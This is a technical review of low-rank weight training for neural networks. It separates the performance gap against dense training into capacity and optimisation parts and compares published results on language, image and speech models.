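# Why neural networks trained from scratch with low-rank weights do worse than dense ones, and whether better training closes the gap

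## Low-rank layers and the two possible causes of a gap

Most layers of a neural network multiply their input by a matrix of trainable weights. In a large model, these matrices account for most of the memory and arithmetic. Low-rank training replaces each large matrix with the product of two thin ones throughout training, which makes the network smaller and saves multiplications. The smaller networks usually perform worse. *Exploring Low Rank Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kamalakara, Locatelli and colleagues, 2022) described a performance gap when low-rank networks train from scratch without special measures. *CoLA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still called the performance loss in language models "non-negligible".

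The gap between low-rank and dense networks has two possible causes. Low-rank matrices can represent fewer functions, so even the best low-rank network may do worse than a dense one. Or a good low-rank network may exist, but training fails to find it. Better training can help only if there is a better low-rank network to find.

### Rank, singular values and loss

An m by n matrix W turns a vector x of n numbers into a vector Wx of m numbers. The rank of W is the number of independent directions that its outputs span. A 4096 by 4096 matrix can have any rank up to 4096. If its rank is 10, every output lies in the same 10-dimensional subspace of the 4096-dimensional space.

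Rank counts directions without regard to how strongly the matrix uses them. Singular values measure the strength. Every matrix takes some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions and stretches each by its own factor. These factors are the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a sum with one term per direction:

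W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here vᵢ is an input direction and uᵢ is the matching output direction, both of length one. The truncated SVD keeps the r largest terms and drops the rest. By a classical theorem, no matrix of rank r is closer to W in the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

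Take a 4 by 4 matrix with singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its rank is 4. Its spectral norm, the largest singular value, is 4. Truncation to rank 2 leaves a squared error of 2² + 1² = 5 out of a total of 30, so it keeps 83% of what papers call the Frobenius energy. The effective rank, in the version that Kamalakara's group uses, is the sum of the singular values divided by the largest, here 10/4 = 2.5. It is a rough count of the directions that the matrix uses in earnest. (Some papers give the same name to a formula based on entropy.)

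Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better for both. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an average loss of about 3.0 and is what a uniform guess among 20 tokens would give.

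### What a low-rank layer saves

A dense layer stores and trains the full m by n matrix W, which has mn parameters and takes mn multiplications per input vector. A low-rank layer replaces W with the product UVᵀ, where U is m by r and V is n by r, and stores and trains only these two factors. The product has rank at most r. For an input x, the layer first computes Vᵀx, which has r entries and takes rn multiplications, and then multiplies the result by U, which takes another mr. The parameters and the multiplications per input each total r(m + n).

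A 4096 by 4096 matrix has mn entries, or about 16.8 million. At rank 1024, the factors hold 1024 × 8192 numbers, or about 8.4 million, which is half as many. At rank 2048, they hold as many numbers as the full matrix, although the layer can still represent only matrices of up to half the full rank. Factoring therefore saves parameters only when the rank is below mn/(m + n). This limit is half the width for a square matrix and more than half the smaller dimension for an oblong one. For a 4096 by 16,384 matrix, it is about 3277.

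Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster network, because a graphics processor has to run two matrix products in sequence instead of one and store the r numbers that the first produces. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) found that their factorised models ran faster than dense ones only at large batch sizes. At a batch size of 256, a model compressed 1.89 times ran 1.18 times as fast as the dense one.

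Papers often give the rank as a rank ratio, a fraction of some dimension of the full matrix, but the dimension differs between papers, so equal ratios can mean different savings. *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) sets r to a quarter of n. *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives r as a fraction of the width of the whole model. For image networks, *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2021) scales r to the number of output channels in a layer times the width of its filters.

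Naive low-rank training treats U and V like two ordinary dense layers. It initialises both randomly in the standard way, applies standard weight decay (a steady pull towards zero) to each factor separately, and uses a standard optimiser, usually Adam or its variant AdamW. Later proposals change one or more of these choices. For example, spectral initialisation starts the factors from the truncated SVD of a random dense matrix, and Frobenius decay penalises the size of the product UVᵀ.

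### Methods with similar names

"Low-rank" also appears in the names of methods that leave the network dense, and their results do not carry over.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) fine-tunes a trained model by freezing a dense matrix W₀ and training only a low-rank correction BA, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. The paper reports that a correction of rank one or two can suffice in GPT-3, whose matrices have full rank 12,288. But the sum is still dense, and W₀ already contains nearly everything the model has learned.

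GaLore trains from scratch, and it keeps dense weights too. Adam normally stores two running averages for every weight. GaLore projects the gradient of W into a space of rank r, keeps Adam's averages there, and projects the resulting step back to full size. It picks a new subspace every few hundred steps, so the accumulated change to W can reach full rank. Zhao and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to a perplexity of 15.64 with GaLore, compared with 15.56 for ordinary training. This is good evidence that low-rank updates suffice, but it doesn't test low-rank weights.

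The table shows memory use for the 4096 by 4096 example at rank 1024, calculated with the formulas of Zhao and colleagues. The last row gives the memory for a low-rank layer, counted the same way, as weights plus Adam's averages.

| Method | What the optimiser changes | Final weight matrix | Numbers held during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense training | W | dense | 3mn = 50.3 million |
| LoRA | B and A, beside a frozen W₀ | dense | mn + 3mr + 3nr = 41.9 million |
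| GaLore | W, through a projected gradient | dense | mn + mr + 2nr = 29.4 million |
| Low-rank layer | U and V | rank at most 1024 | 3r(m + n) = 25.2 million |

*Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses "low-rank pre-training" to cover optimiser methods such as GaLore, adapters periodically merged into dense weights during training, and changed architectures. Even some of the changed architectures differ from the low-rank layer defined above. CoLA, for example, puts a nonlinear function between its two thin matrices, so they don't multiply out to a single matrix.

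Compression after training, by contrast, takes a trained dense network and replaces its weight matrices with low-rank approximations, in the simplest case by truncated SVD. Truncated SVD gives the closest matrix of a given rank to the original, but that matrix doesn't necessarily best preserve what the network does, as *COMPOT* (2026) discusses. Many newer methods therefore also account for the inputs each layer receives. In all these methods, dense training has already found good weights before the rank is reduced.

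### Splitting the gap

Write L_naive for the final loss of naive low-rank training, L_dense for the final loss of the dense network, and L_best(r) for the lowest loss that any network with factors of rank r can reach. Then

L_naive − L_dense = [L_naive − L_best(r)] + [L_best(r) − L_dense].

The optimisation gap, L_naive − L_best(r), is the part that arises because training does not reach the best network of rank r. The capacity gap, L_best(r) − L_dense, is the part that would remain if it did. Zhao's team give both as possible reasons why low-rank reparameterisation underperforms: the best weight matrices may not be low-rank, and the change of parameters alters the course of training.

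Linear regression gives an example of a pure capacity gap. Suppose the data follow y = W* x, where the matrix W* has singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one. A dense layer can reach zero error. The best rank-2 layer has an expected squared error of 5, and no optimiser can improve on that. If a training run at rank 2 stops at an error of 7, then 5 of the 7 come from limited capacity and the other 2 from optimisation.

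Nobody can do this calculation for a deep network, because L_best(r) is unknown. There is no formula for the minimum, and even when one training run has stopped improving, another might reach a lower loss. But any network of the same shape and rank that has a lower loss than the naively trained one gives a lower bound on the optimisation gap. Its loss is at least L_best(r), so the gap is at least the naive loss minus this network's loss.

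For example, Janson and colleagues trained a low-rank language model of 94 million parameters with plain AdamW and reached a perplexity of 26.43. The same architecture reached 21.86 with Spectron, their optimiser that limits how much each step can change the product matrix. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the AdamW run's loss was at least 0.19 nats higher than it needed to be at that rank. For their model of 297 million parameters, the difference between the two optimisers was only 0.06 nats, but AdamW may still have been far from the optimum, since Spectron may have missed it too.

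Bounds of this kind can only limit how large the capacity gap is. Each improvement at fixed rank shows that some of the gap came from optimisation, but a poor result can't show that the capacity gap is large, because better training might improve it. A comparison across ranks can't show this on its own either. In *LaX*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier at ranks 256, 128 and 64, and accuracy fell from 75.2% to 74.5% to 71.3%. They attribute the drop to lower capacity, which is plausible, but training might also get harder as the factors get thinner.

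The dense loss also comes from an imperfect run. Every matrix of rank r is an ordinary m by n matrix, so the best dense network is at least as good as the best low-rank one. But a particular dense run may be worse than the best low-rank network, which makes the capacity gap negative. A fair test therefore gives the dense network a strong optimiser too. Janson's group trained their dense baselines with Muon, which sets all the singular values of each update to about one and is half of Spectron's method. Random variation between runs also affects the measured gap. According to Shivagunde and colleagues, comparisons in this field rely almost entirely on validation perplexity from single runs with one random seed.

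The two causes above are easiest to separate using training loss, which is what the optimiser lowers. Validation loss, measured on examples not used in training, also depends on overfitting. A rank limit makes it harder to memorise examples, and Khodak's group derive a bound on the error from overfitting that grows with the square root of the rank. On a small dataset, a low-rank network can therefore have a higher training loss than a dense one but a lower validation loss. Andriianov and colleagues saw a related effect in dense networks trained on 3,000 handwritten digits with 60% of the labels replaced at random. A penalty that lowers effective rank raised accuracy on clean test data by up to 17.8 points over ordinary weight decay.

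This complication mostly doesn't arise with language models. They are usually trained on each piece of text only once, so their training and validation losses stay close together, and a gap in perplexity mostly reflects a gap in training loss. The image classifiers in *LaX* were trained for 300 passes over their data, so a gap in their test accuracy reflects both how well they fit the training data and how much they overfit it.

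### Equal tokens, equal compute or equal parameters

The size of the gap also depends on what the two networks have in common.

Matching by tokens keeps the network's shape and the amount of training data fixed and replaces only the dense layers with low-rank ones. This measures how much the replacement worsens performance. Zhao's experiments use this method, and the split into capacity and optimisation applies to them most directly. The comparison does not take into account that the low-rank network uses less arithmetic and memory.

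Matching by compute gives both networks the same number of training operations and tests which design makes better use of them. At rank 1024, the 4096 by 4096 layer needs half the multiplications per token, so the low-rank network can train on about twice as many tokens with the same compute. Janson's group found that a low-rank model of 454 million parameters matched a dense one of 780 million at equal compute. The low-rank model could still have been substantially worse at equal tokens and caught up by training on more data. The two models also took different amounts of time to train, because dense training ran on better-optimised software.

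Comparing networks with equal parameter counts shows which design is better for a given amount of storage, which matters most to someone who has to deploy the model. The low-rank network can then be wider. With the rank at a quarter of the width, a square low-rank layer has as many parameters as the dense 4096 by 4096 layer when its width is about 5,793. Janson's low-rank models beat dense models of equal size. However, each low-rank model was trained with as much compute as the larger dense model it was derived from, so part of the advantage may come from longer training.

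### Why low-rank training looked promising

Researchers were optimistic about low-rank training mainly because they could often compress trained dense networks. Zhang and colleagues cite the low effective rank of trained weight matrices as the motivation for this line of work, and Janson's group also cites the success of LoRA. If the trained matrices are nearly low-rank, training them at full rank seems wasteful.

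This argument is only about capacity, one of the two possible causes of the gap. A compressed network is a low-rank network with a known loss, so L_best(r) can be no higher than that loss. Training from random factors might still not reach it.

Trained networks also compress less than the motivation for low-rank layers suggests. Andriianov's group compressed language models of 500 million parameters, allowing the validation loss to rise by 4%. They could shrink a model trained with standard weight decay by a factor of only 1.14. The factor of 1.89 quoted earlier required a penalty throughout training that subtracts roughly the same amount from every singular value, which drives the small ones towards zero. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports that networks cut to rank 50 performed no better than chance, even though they kept about 88% of the Frobenius energy. Their performance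 began to recover only around rank 80 to 100.

Still, a failed truncation is weak evidence against low-rank weights, because the best network of rank r need not resemble a truncated dense one. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) compares the two using a linear map that translates the internal state of GPT-2 Small into a form the model's output layer can read. Truncating the trained full-rank map to rank 64 raised its error by 54%, while a map trained at rank 64 from the start had an error within 7% of the full-rank map's. However, a single linear map attached to a frozen model is far easier to train than a deep network in which every layer is low-rank.

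## Direct comparisons of low-rank and dense training

Many tests of low-rank language models use the same set-up, which Zhao's team also used for GaLore in 2024. The dense models follow the design of LLaMA, Meta's family of open language models, and have 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They train on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, without repeating any text. The low-rank versions factorise every matrix in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and in the feedforward layers, which process each token separately. The input embedding and the output layer stay dense. The rank is a quarter of the model's width, or a third for the 130-million-parameter model. This reduces the largest model from 1,339 million parameters to 609 million.

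### Language models on C4

Zhao's dense models reached perplexities of 34.06, 24.36, 18.80 and 15.56 at the four sizes. The plain low-rank models, whose layers are just products UVᵀ, did far worse, and the largest ended at 142.53. Mo, Huang and Pan (2025) still used these figures as their low-rank baseline in *Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining via Low-Rank Riemannian Optimization*.

Two other groups trained plain low-rank models again in 2025 and got much better results. Zhang and colleagues used them as a baseline for LaX, their modified low-rank layer. *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2025) included them in a benchmark of memory-saving methods. The table gives validation perplexities.

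| Training run | 60M | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Zhao's team | 34.06 | 24.36 | 18.80 | 15.56 |
| Plain low-rank, Zhao's team | 78.18 | 45.51 | 37.41 | 142.53 |
| Plain low-rank, Zhang and colleagues | 36.25 | 26.84 | 21.18 | 16.54 |
| Dense with Adam, Glentis and colleagues | 30.05 | 23.13 | 18.76 | 16.52 |
| Dense with Stable-SPAM, Glentis and colleagues | 28.77 | 22.20 | 16.80 | 13.97 |
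| Plain low-rank, Glentis and colleagues | 35.13 | 26.71 | 21.77 | 18.22 |

Glentis and colleagues, who drew both factors at random, suspect that Zhao's team started one of them at zero. If U is zero, the layer outputs zero, and no gradient passes back through it to V or to earlier layers. This explanation is a guess about another group's code, and it doesn't account for the largest model doing worst. But the newer results show that the old figures came from a bad training recipe and greatly overstate the usual gap.

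In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, the gap in loss is 0.06, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.06 nats at the four model sizes. These values are probably too small. The group trained only the low-rank models and copied the dense scores from earlier papers, and those dense models seem not to have been trained as well as they could have been. A well-trained dense network should do at least as well as a low-rank one, but when the group raised the rank of its smallest model from 128 to 224, perplexity fell to 33.45, which is better than the dense score of 34.06.

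Glentis and colleagues trained the low-rank and dense models on the same data and searched over learning rates for each, although they could try only a few settings at 1B. When the dense models are trained with Adam, the low-rank models are worse by 0.16, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.10 nats. These gaps are the better estimate of how much worse naive low-rank training does in this set-up.

Training the dense model with a better optimiser widens the gap. Stable-SPAM is a version of Adam that periodically resets its running averages to zero and clips unusually large gradients. At 1B parameters, it lowered the dense model's loss by 0.17 nats, which is more than the gap between dense and low-rank training under Adam. The plain low-rank models have a loss 0.18 to 0.27 nats higher than the dense models trained with Stable-SPAM.

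That comparison favours the dense models, because the low-rank ones were trained without such aids. Glentis and colleagues also tried resets on the low-rank model, along with rebalancing its two factors every 200 updates without changing their product. With these changes, the 1B model reached a perplexity of 15.01, a loss 0.07 nats higher than that of the best dense run. The measured gap at this size therefore ranges from 0.06 to 0.27 nats, depending on who trained the two models and how.

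Plain low-rank models did about as well as dense models made narrower to have the same number of parameters. Mo and colleagues' narrower dense models reached perplexities of 25.34 with 94 million parameters and 21.40 with 185 million. Zhang and colleagues' plain low-rank models reached 26.84 and 21.18 with the same parameter counts and numbers of training tokens. Removing layers from the dense model was worse than either at the smaller size, with a perplexity of 28.49.

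### What CoLA, SLTrain and LaX add

Several low-rank methods come close to or beat the copied dense scores. Most add something to the product UVᵀ. The table shows what each method's layer computes from its input x, and the perplexities that Zhang and colleagues list.

| Method | Layer output | 60M | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain low-rank | UVᵀx | 36.25 | 26.84 | 21.18 | 16.54 |
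| SLTrain | UVᵀx + Sx | 34.15 | 26.04 | 19.42 | 16.14 |
| CoLA | Uσ(Vᵀx) | 34.04 | 24.48 | 19.40 | 15.52 |
| LaX | U(Vᵀx + h) | 33.54 | 24.63 | 18.90 | 15.51 |
| LORO | UVᵀx | 33.96 | 24.59 | 18.84 | 15.19 |

With its nonlinear function σ between the factors, a CoLA layer can represent functions that no single matrix can represent, whatever its rank.

SLTrain adds a sparse matrix to the low-rank weights, in which only a small share of the entries can be nonzero. This can remove the rank limit with few nonzero entries. For example, a 2048 by 2048 identity matrix has full rank although only 0.05% of its entries are nonzero. Glentis and colleagues let 10% of the entries be nonzero, and the perplexity of their 1B model fell from 18.22 to 15.40.

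*LOST* (2025) also combines a low-rank part with a sparse part. SLTrain places its sparse entries at random, while LOST uses an SVD to divide the initial weights between the two parts (Li, Yin and colleagues, *ELAS*, 2026). LOST reached lower perplexity than dense training at three of the four model sizes, but its dense scores again came from earlier papers.

LaX reuses the r numbers that the preceding layer of the same kind computed from its own input, written as h in the table. The output still lies in an r-dimensional subspace, but it now depends on the inputs of two layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra capacity this provides. However, LaX also adds a normalisation step, and it let them use a learning rate about four to ten times higher. Some of the gain may therefore come from easier training.

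None of these three scores shows that the plain product can train well. The modified layers represent different functions from the plain product, so CoLA's loss is not an upper bound on the loss of the best plain network of the same rank. Perhaps no optimiser could train a plain 1B model of rank 512 to reach CoLA's 15.52.

LORO, from Mo and colleagues, changes only the updates. It tries to move the product UVᵀ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest among matrices of rank r. The trained layer is still just that product, so LORO's results are evidence about plain low-rank networks. Li and colleagues based their own method on LORO because it adds nothing that would slow the finished model. LORO's losses are 0.07 to 0.12 nats lower than those of the ordinary low-rank runs, so at least that much of the loss in those runs was avoidable at the same rank.

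Mo and colleagues also report that their 1B LORO model beat the dense one by 2%, with a perplexity of 15.19 against 15.56. This result depends on using the old dense score. Glentis and colleagues trained a dense model with Stable-SPAM on the same number of tokens and reached 13.97, well below LORO's perplexity.

### Feedforward layers in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters

In *Building on Efficient Foundations*, Wei, Moalla and colleagues (2024) trained both dense and low-rank language models at four sizes. They factorised only the feedforward layers, which hold over 60% of a typical language model's parameters, and left the first feedforward block dense because factorising it could noticeably hurt performance. In the main comparison, the rank was a quarter of the model's width, which left each factorised block with about 32% of its original parameters. This reduced the largest model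 from 1,274 million parameters to 744 million.

Each dense model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio for dense training. The data came from RefinedWeb, another filtered collection of web text. In one set of runs, the low-rank models trained on the same number of tokens as the dense models. In a second set, they trained longer, until they had used the same amount of compute.

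| Dense model | Dense loss | Low-rank loss, equal tokens | Gap | Low-rank loss, equal compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110M | 3.257 | 3.375 | 0.118 | 3.293 | 0.036 |
| 335M | 2.906 | 3.025 | 0.119 | 2.936 | 0.030 |
| 729M | 2.659 | 2.753 | 0.093 | 2.692 | 0.032 |
| 1,274M | 2.523 | 2.606 | 0.084 | 2.546 | 0.024 |

When low-rank and dense models train on the same number of tokens, the loss gap between them falls from about 0.12 to 0.08 nats as the models grow. With twice the rank, which keeps 63% of the feedforward parameters, the gap falls from 0.045 to 0.032. Wei and colleagues conclude that low-rank models improve faster with scale and expect them to overtake dense ones at equal compute if the trend continues. Four model sizes are weak evidence for that forecast, especially since the gap did not shrink between the first two.

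Training low-rank models on more tokens closes most of the gap. At the 335M size, increasing the low-rank model's training data from 6.7 billion to 10.2 billion tokens reduced the gap from 0.119 to 0.030 nats. The dense model was still ahead at every size. But Wei and colleagues trained the dense models with a ratio of tokens to parameters chosen to suit them, and did not look for the best ratio for low-rank models.

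Another design, with a rank of half the width in the feedforward layers and a smaller attention module, did better at equal compute. Its 219M-parameter model reached a perplexity of 17.89, against 18.29 for the dense 335M model, and its 464M model reached 14.27, against 14.29 for the dense 729M model. Janson and colleagues also found a match at equal compute in 2026, but they factorised the attention layers as well and used a special optimiser.

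Wei and colleagues then trained models of this second design and dense models on 300 billion tokens each, far more than is usual for models of their size.

| Dense model | Low-rank model | Dense perplexity | Low-rank perplexity | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110M | 81M | 16.02 | 17.30 | 0.077 |
| 335M | 219M | 12.34 | 13.38 | 0.081 |
| 729M | 464M | 10.76 | 11.61 | 0.076 |

Here the gap hardly changes with size. The dense models also scored higher at all three sizes on every task in the detailed results. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the dense 729M model got 43.3% right and its low-rank counterpart 40.5%. Factorisation may not explain the whole gap, because the low-rank models also have fewer attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Having fewer heads halves the internal width of the attention layers in the two larger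 models.

The low-rank models did no worse than dense models with the same number of parameters. Interpolating between the dense results, with loss treated as linear in the logarithm of model size, gives a perplexity of about 11.65 for a dense model with 464 million parameters. The low-rank model of that size reached 11.61. This agrees with the C4 comparison, where plain factorisation and a narrower dense model performed about equally well.

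Wei and colleagues used spectral initialisation, which tends to help low-rank training, so the gap might have been larger with naive initialisation. But in the comparisons at 20 tokens per parameter, they trained both kinds of network with the usual learning rate for dense models of that size. The low-rank models might have done better with a learning rate tuned for them.

### Image classifiers

In image networks, the accuracy lost through factorisation depends strongly on the architecture. In 2021, Khodak and colleagues compared VGG19, a plain stack of convolutional layers, with a widened ResNet32, in which skip connections add each block's input to its output. They used the dense networks' optimiser settings and factorised all layers except the first and last. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, for plain low-rank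 networks that keep 10%, 5% or 2% of the dense parameters.

| Network and data | Dense | 10% | 5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 93.75 | 90.71 | 88.08 | 80.81 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 94.49 | 93.59 | 92.45 | 87.95 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 73.42 | 62.32 | 54.97 | 42.80 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 75.41 | 72.71 | 67.86 | 61.08 |

With 10% of the parameters, VGG19 lost 11.1 points on CIFAR-100 and ResNet32 lost only 2.7, even though the low-rank VGG19 kept more parameters (about 2 million against 0.75 million). The results are averages of three runs, and the differences are much larger than the variation between runs. For example, the standard deviation for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 was 0.42 points with 10% of the parameters and 0.85 with 2%.

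A shortage of parameters can't explain the poor VGG19 results. Khodak and colleagues list results from other papers for sparse networks, in which most weights are fixed at zero from the start. A sparse VGG19 with 10% of the weights reached 72.84% on CIFAR-100, almost as good as the dense network, so something about factorisation itself hurts VGG19. The order was reversed on ResNet32, where the low-rank network reached 72.71% and the sparse one 69.70%. One possible reason is that ResNet32's skip connections carry information past the narrow layers, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

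The gap also depends on which layers are low-rank. Wei and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, an image network built like a language model, on CIFAR-10 with a rank of 24 in its feedforward layers, a sixteenth of the width. Accuracy fell from 92.49% to 89.56% when they factorised every feedforward block, but only to 92.09% when they left the first one dense. They also left the first block dense in their language models, so the gaps in those experiments may be smaller than they would be with every block factorised.

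On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Zhang and colleagues found smaller differences. A dense vision transformer with 87 million parameters scored 76.74%, and its plain low-rank version scored 75.20%. For a dense transformer with 304 million parameters and its low-rank version, the scores were 77.10% and 76.81%. The small gap at the larger size may reflect overfitting. The larger dense network has 3.5 times as many parameters as the smaller one but scored less than half a point higher, so its extra capacity helped little on test images.

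### A favourable case in speech recognition

In *Full-Rank No More*, Fernandez-Lopez, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that a low-rank speech recogniser can beat its dense counterpart. Their dense model has 243 million parameters and combines attention, feedforward and convolutional layers. They trained versions of it on the LibriSpeech and LRS3 datasets and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In this paper, the rank ratio is the rank as a fraction of each matrix's smaller dimension.

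| Factorised layers | Rank ratio | Parameters | Error on LRS3 | Error on LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 243M | 1.99% | 2.66% |
| Attention | 0.25 | 211M | 2.50% | 2.84% |
| Attention | 0.12 | 194M | 1.92% | 2.61% |
| Attention | 0.06 | 186M | 1.92% | 2.73% |
| Feedforward | 0.50 | 189M | 2.40% | 2.92% |
| Feedforward | 0.25 | 145M | 2.41% | 2.97% |

The improvement appears only when the attention layers alone are low-rank, and it is tiny. The LRS3 test set contains 0.9 hours of speech, so at 150 words a minute the difference between 1.99% and 1.92% is about six words. In the attention results, the network with the highest rank did worst on both datasets. Limited capacity can't explain that, so the poor score must come from training, overfitting or chance, any of which could also produce a gain of 0.07 points.

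Low-rank feedforward layers, which contain most of the model's parameters, raised the error on both datasets, even at half the full rank. Factorising the attention and feedforward layers together at the same rank ratio often made training unstable. At ratios of 0.23 and 0.25, the group had to use larger batches to keep training stable.

Fernandez-Lopez and colleagues got their best small model by choosing ranks layer by layer. They found that in a trained dense model, the attention matrices had lower rank than the feedforward matrices, and the early layers had lower rank than the late ones. They gave the low-rank model ranks that followed this pattern. It had 115 million parameters and reached error rates of 2.11% and 2.74%, close to the dense results. A model of about the same size with uniform ranks reached 2.47% and 2.83%.

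All the speech models in these comparisons started from spectral initialisation, which the group had found more stable than ordinary random factors. The result is therefore evidence that careful low-rank training can nearly match dense training on this task, but it doesn't show that naive training can.

### Single runs and competing explanations

Small differences in these comparisons may be due to chance. Wei and colleagues trained each large model only once because repeated runs would have cost too much. They argue that single runs are reliable at this scale because losses tend to follow smooth curves as models grow. That argument is reasonable for their gaps of about 0.1 nats between models trained on the same number of tokens, since these gaps have the same sign at every size, but it is less convincing for a difference of 0.02 nats between two designs at equal compute.

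Results can differ even more between research groups. At the 1B scale, Zhang and colleagues and Glentis and colleagues trained plain low-rank models of the same rank on the same number of C4 tokens, and got perplexities of 16.54 and 18.22 respectively. The difference, 0.10 nats, is as large as the gap Glentis and colleagues measured between dense and low-rank models trained with Adam. Learning rates are a likely reason, since Zhang and colleagues found that plain low-rank models were much more sensitive to the learning rate than CoLA models.

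Measuring the gap precisely would not show whether lost capacity or poor training causes it. The gap that Wei and colleagues found at equal tokens shrinks as models grow. Lost capacity could explain this, because the rank rises from 192 to 512 along with the width, but so could a training problem that becomes milder in larger models. The gap that remains after 300 billion tokens is also ambiguous. A slow start alone is unlikely to explain it, but either lost capacity or long training that settles on a poor solution could.

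Another comparison by Wei and colleagues suggests that the rank limit does not fully explain the gap. They replaced the low-rank feedforward layers with products of two block-diagonal matrices, whose nonzero entries all lie in blocks along the diagonal, and shuffled the intermediate values between the two multiplications. Such a product can have full rank with the same number of parameters, but it did slightly worse than the low-rank product at all four model sizes, with a loss of 2.625 against 2.606 in the largest model. However, these layers also train less smoothly than dense ones, so this comparison does not separate the effects of capacity and optimisation either.

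## Experiments that separate training difficulty from lost capacity

When Wei and colleagues replaced low-rank layers with block-diagonal ones, they changed both what the network could represent and how easily it trained. Other experiments keep what the finished network can represent fixed. Some factorise a layer without limiting its rank, so any harm must come from training. Others fix the finished network's rank and change only how it is trained. Any improvement over naive training gives a lower bound on the optimisation gap, even if extra weights were used during training.

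Longer training also improves low-rank networks without changing their rank, so all of that improvement counts towards the optimisation gap under the definition used so far. But dense networks improve with longer training too, so the most informative comparisons give the ordinary and the improved low-rank runs the same data and compute.

### Factorising without limiting the rank

In 2021, Khodak and colleagues trained image networks whose weight matrices were products of factors wide enough to produce any matrix of the original shape. Multiplying the factors together after training gives an ordinary dense network. The factorised and dense networks can represent exactly the same functions, so they have the same capacity.

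They tried three versions. For an m by n matrix, the full-width version uses factors with m columns each, and the wide version uses 3m. The deep version puts a third, square matrix between two full-width factors. They trained all three with the dense network's routine, applying ordinary weight decay to each factor. The table gives test accuracy for ResNets of three depths, averaged over three runs.

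| Data | Layers | Dense | Full width | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 92.66 | 92.11 | 92.26 | 91.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56 | 93.15 | 92.95 | 93.08 | 92.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 110 | 93.61 | 93.73 | 93.53 | 93.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 68.17 | 68.84 | 69.23 | 67.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56 | 70.25 | 70.60 | 70.69 | 69.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 110 | 72.11 | 72.33 | 71.70 | 71.28 |

With 32 layers, full-width factorisation lowers accuracy by 0.55 points on CIFAR-10 but raises it by 0.67 points on CIFAR-100. Across all six comparisons, it raises accuracy in four and lowers it in two, with an average gain of 0.1 points. Differences this small may be chance, since the accuracy of a wider dense ResNet32 on CIFAR-100 in the same paper had a standard deviation of 1.26 points over three runs. Only the deep version does worse every time, by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

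So writing a matrix as a product of two factors does not consistently harm these networks. But the table shows test accuracy, and the factored networks could still fit the training data worse. The penalties also differed, because weight decay on two factors acts on their product differently from weight decay on a single matrix. With Frobenius decay instead, the full-width factored networks beat the dense ones in all six cases.

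The low-rank networks in the same paper had 10% of the dense parameters and lost far more accuracy, between 2.7 and 11.1 points on CIFAR-100. If factorising alone lowers accuracy by half a point at most, most of these losses must come from the low rank.

That still leaves both explanations open, because thin factors also restrict how training can change the weights. A small change to U and V can change the product only by adding matrices whose outputs lie in the directions U already produces, or which respond only to the input directions V already uses. Full-width factors normally cover every direction, so this restriction disappears along with the rank limit. The full-width experiment therefore tests only the difficulty of training a product of factors instead of a single matrix, and it gives no lower bound on the optimisation gap of a low-rank network.

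### Self-guided training

Wei and colleagues kept the final rank fixed and added a temporary dense matrix to each low-rank layer. They call the method self-guided training. During the first part of training, the layer's output is

o = αWx + (1 − α)U(Vᵀx),

where W is the temporary matrix and α is a number that falls from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve.

W starts equal to the product of the initial factors, so adding it does not change what the network initially computes. While α is 1, only W affects the output, and the factors receive no gradient. As α falls, W contributes less, and the factors contribute more and receive larger gradients. In the main experiments, α reaches zero halfway through training, and the rest of the run is ordinary low-rank training. The finished layer is UVᵀ, at its original rank.

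Wei and colleagues argue that early in training, when hidden units take on different roles, the units settle into these roles more easily with a dense matrix than with two factors. One reason is that many pairs of factors have the same product. For example, doubling U and halving V leaves the output unchanged but alters the next gradient step. In self-guided training, the factors therefore take over after the units have specialised.

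Multiplying by W adds compute to training, so the group mostly used a random version that needs less. In each forward pass, the layer uses the mixture above with probability α and only U(Vᵀx) otherwise. Since α averages one half over the cosine curve, the dense matrix is used in about half of the passes. Over the whole run, this adds a quarter of the compute that dense feedforward layers would need. Using the mixture in every pass lowered perplexity by only about 0.1 more.

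The table gives perplexities for models with low-rank feedforward layers whose rank is a quarter of the width. "Equal tokens" and "equal compute" mean that the low-rank model was trained on the same number of tokens or with the same compute as the dense model.

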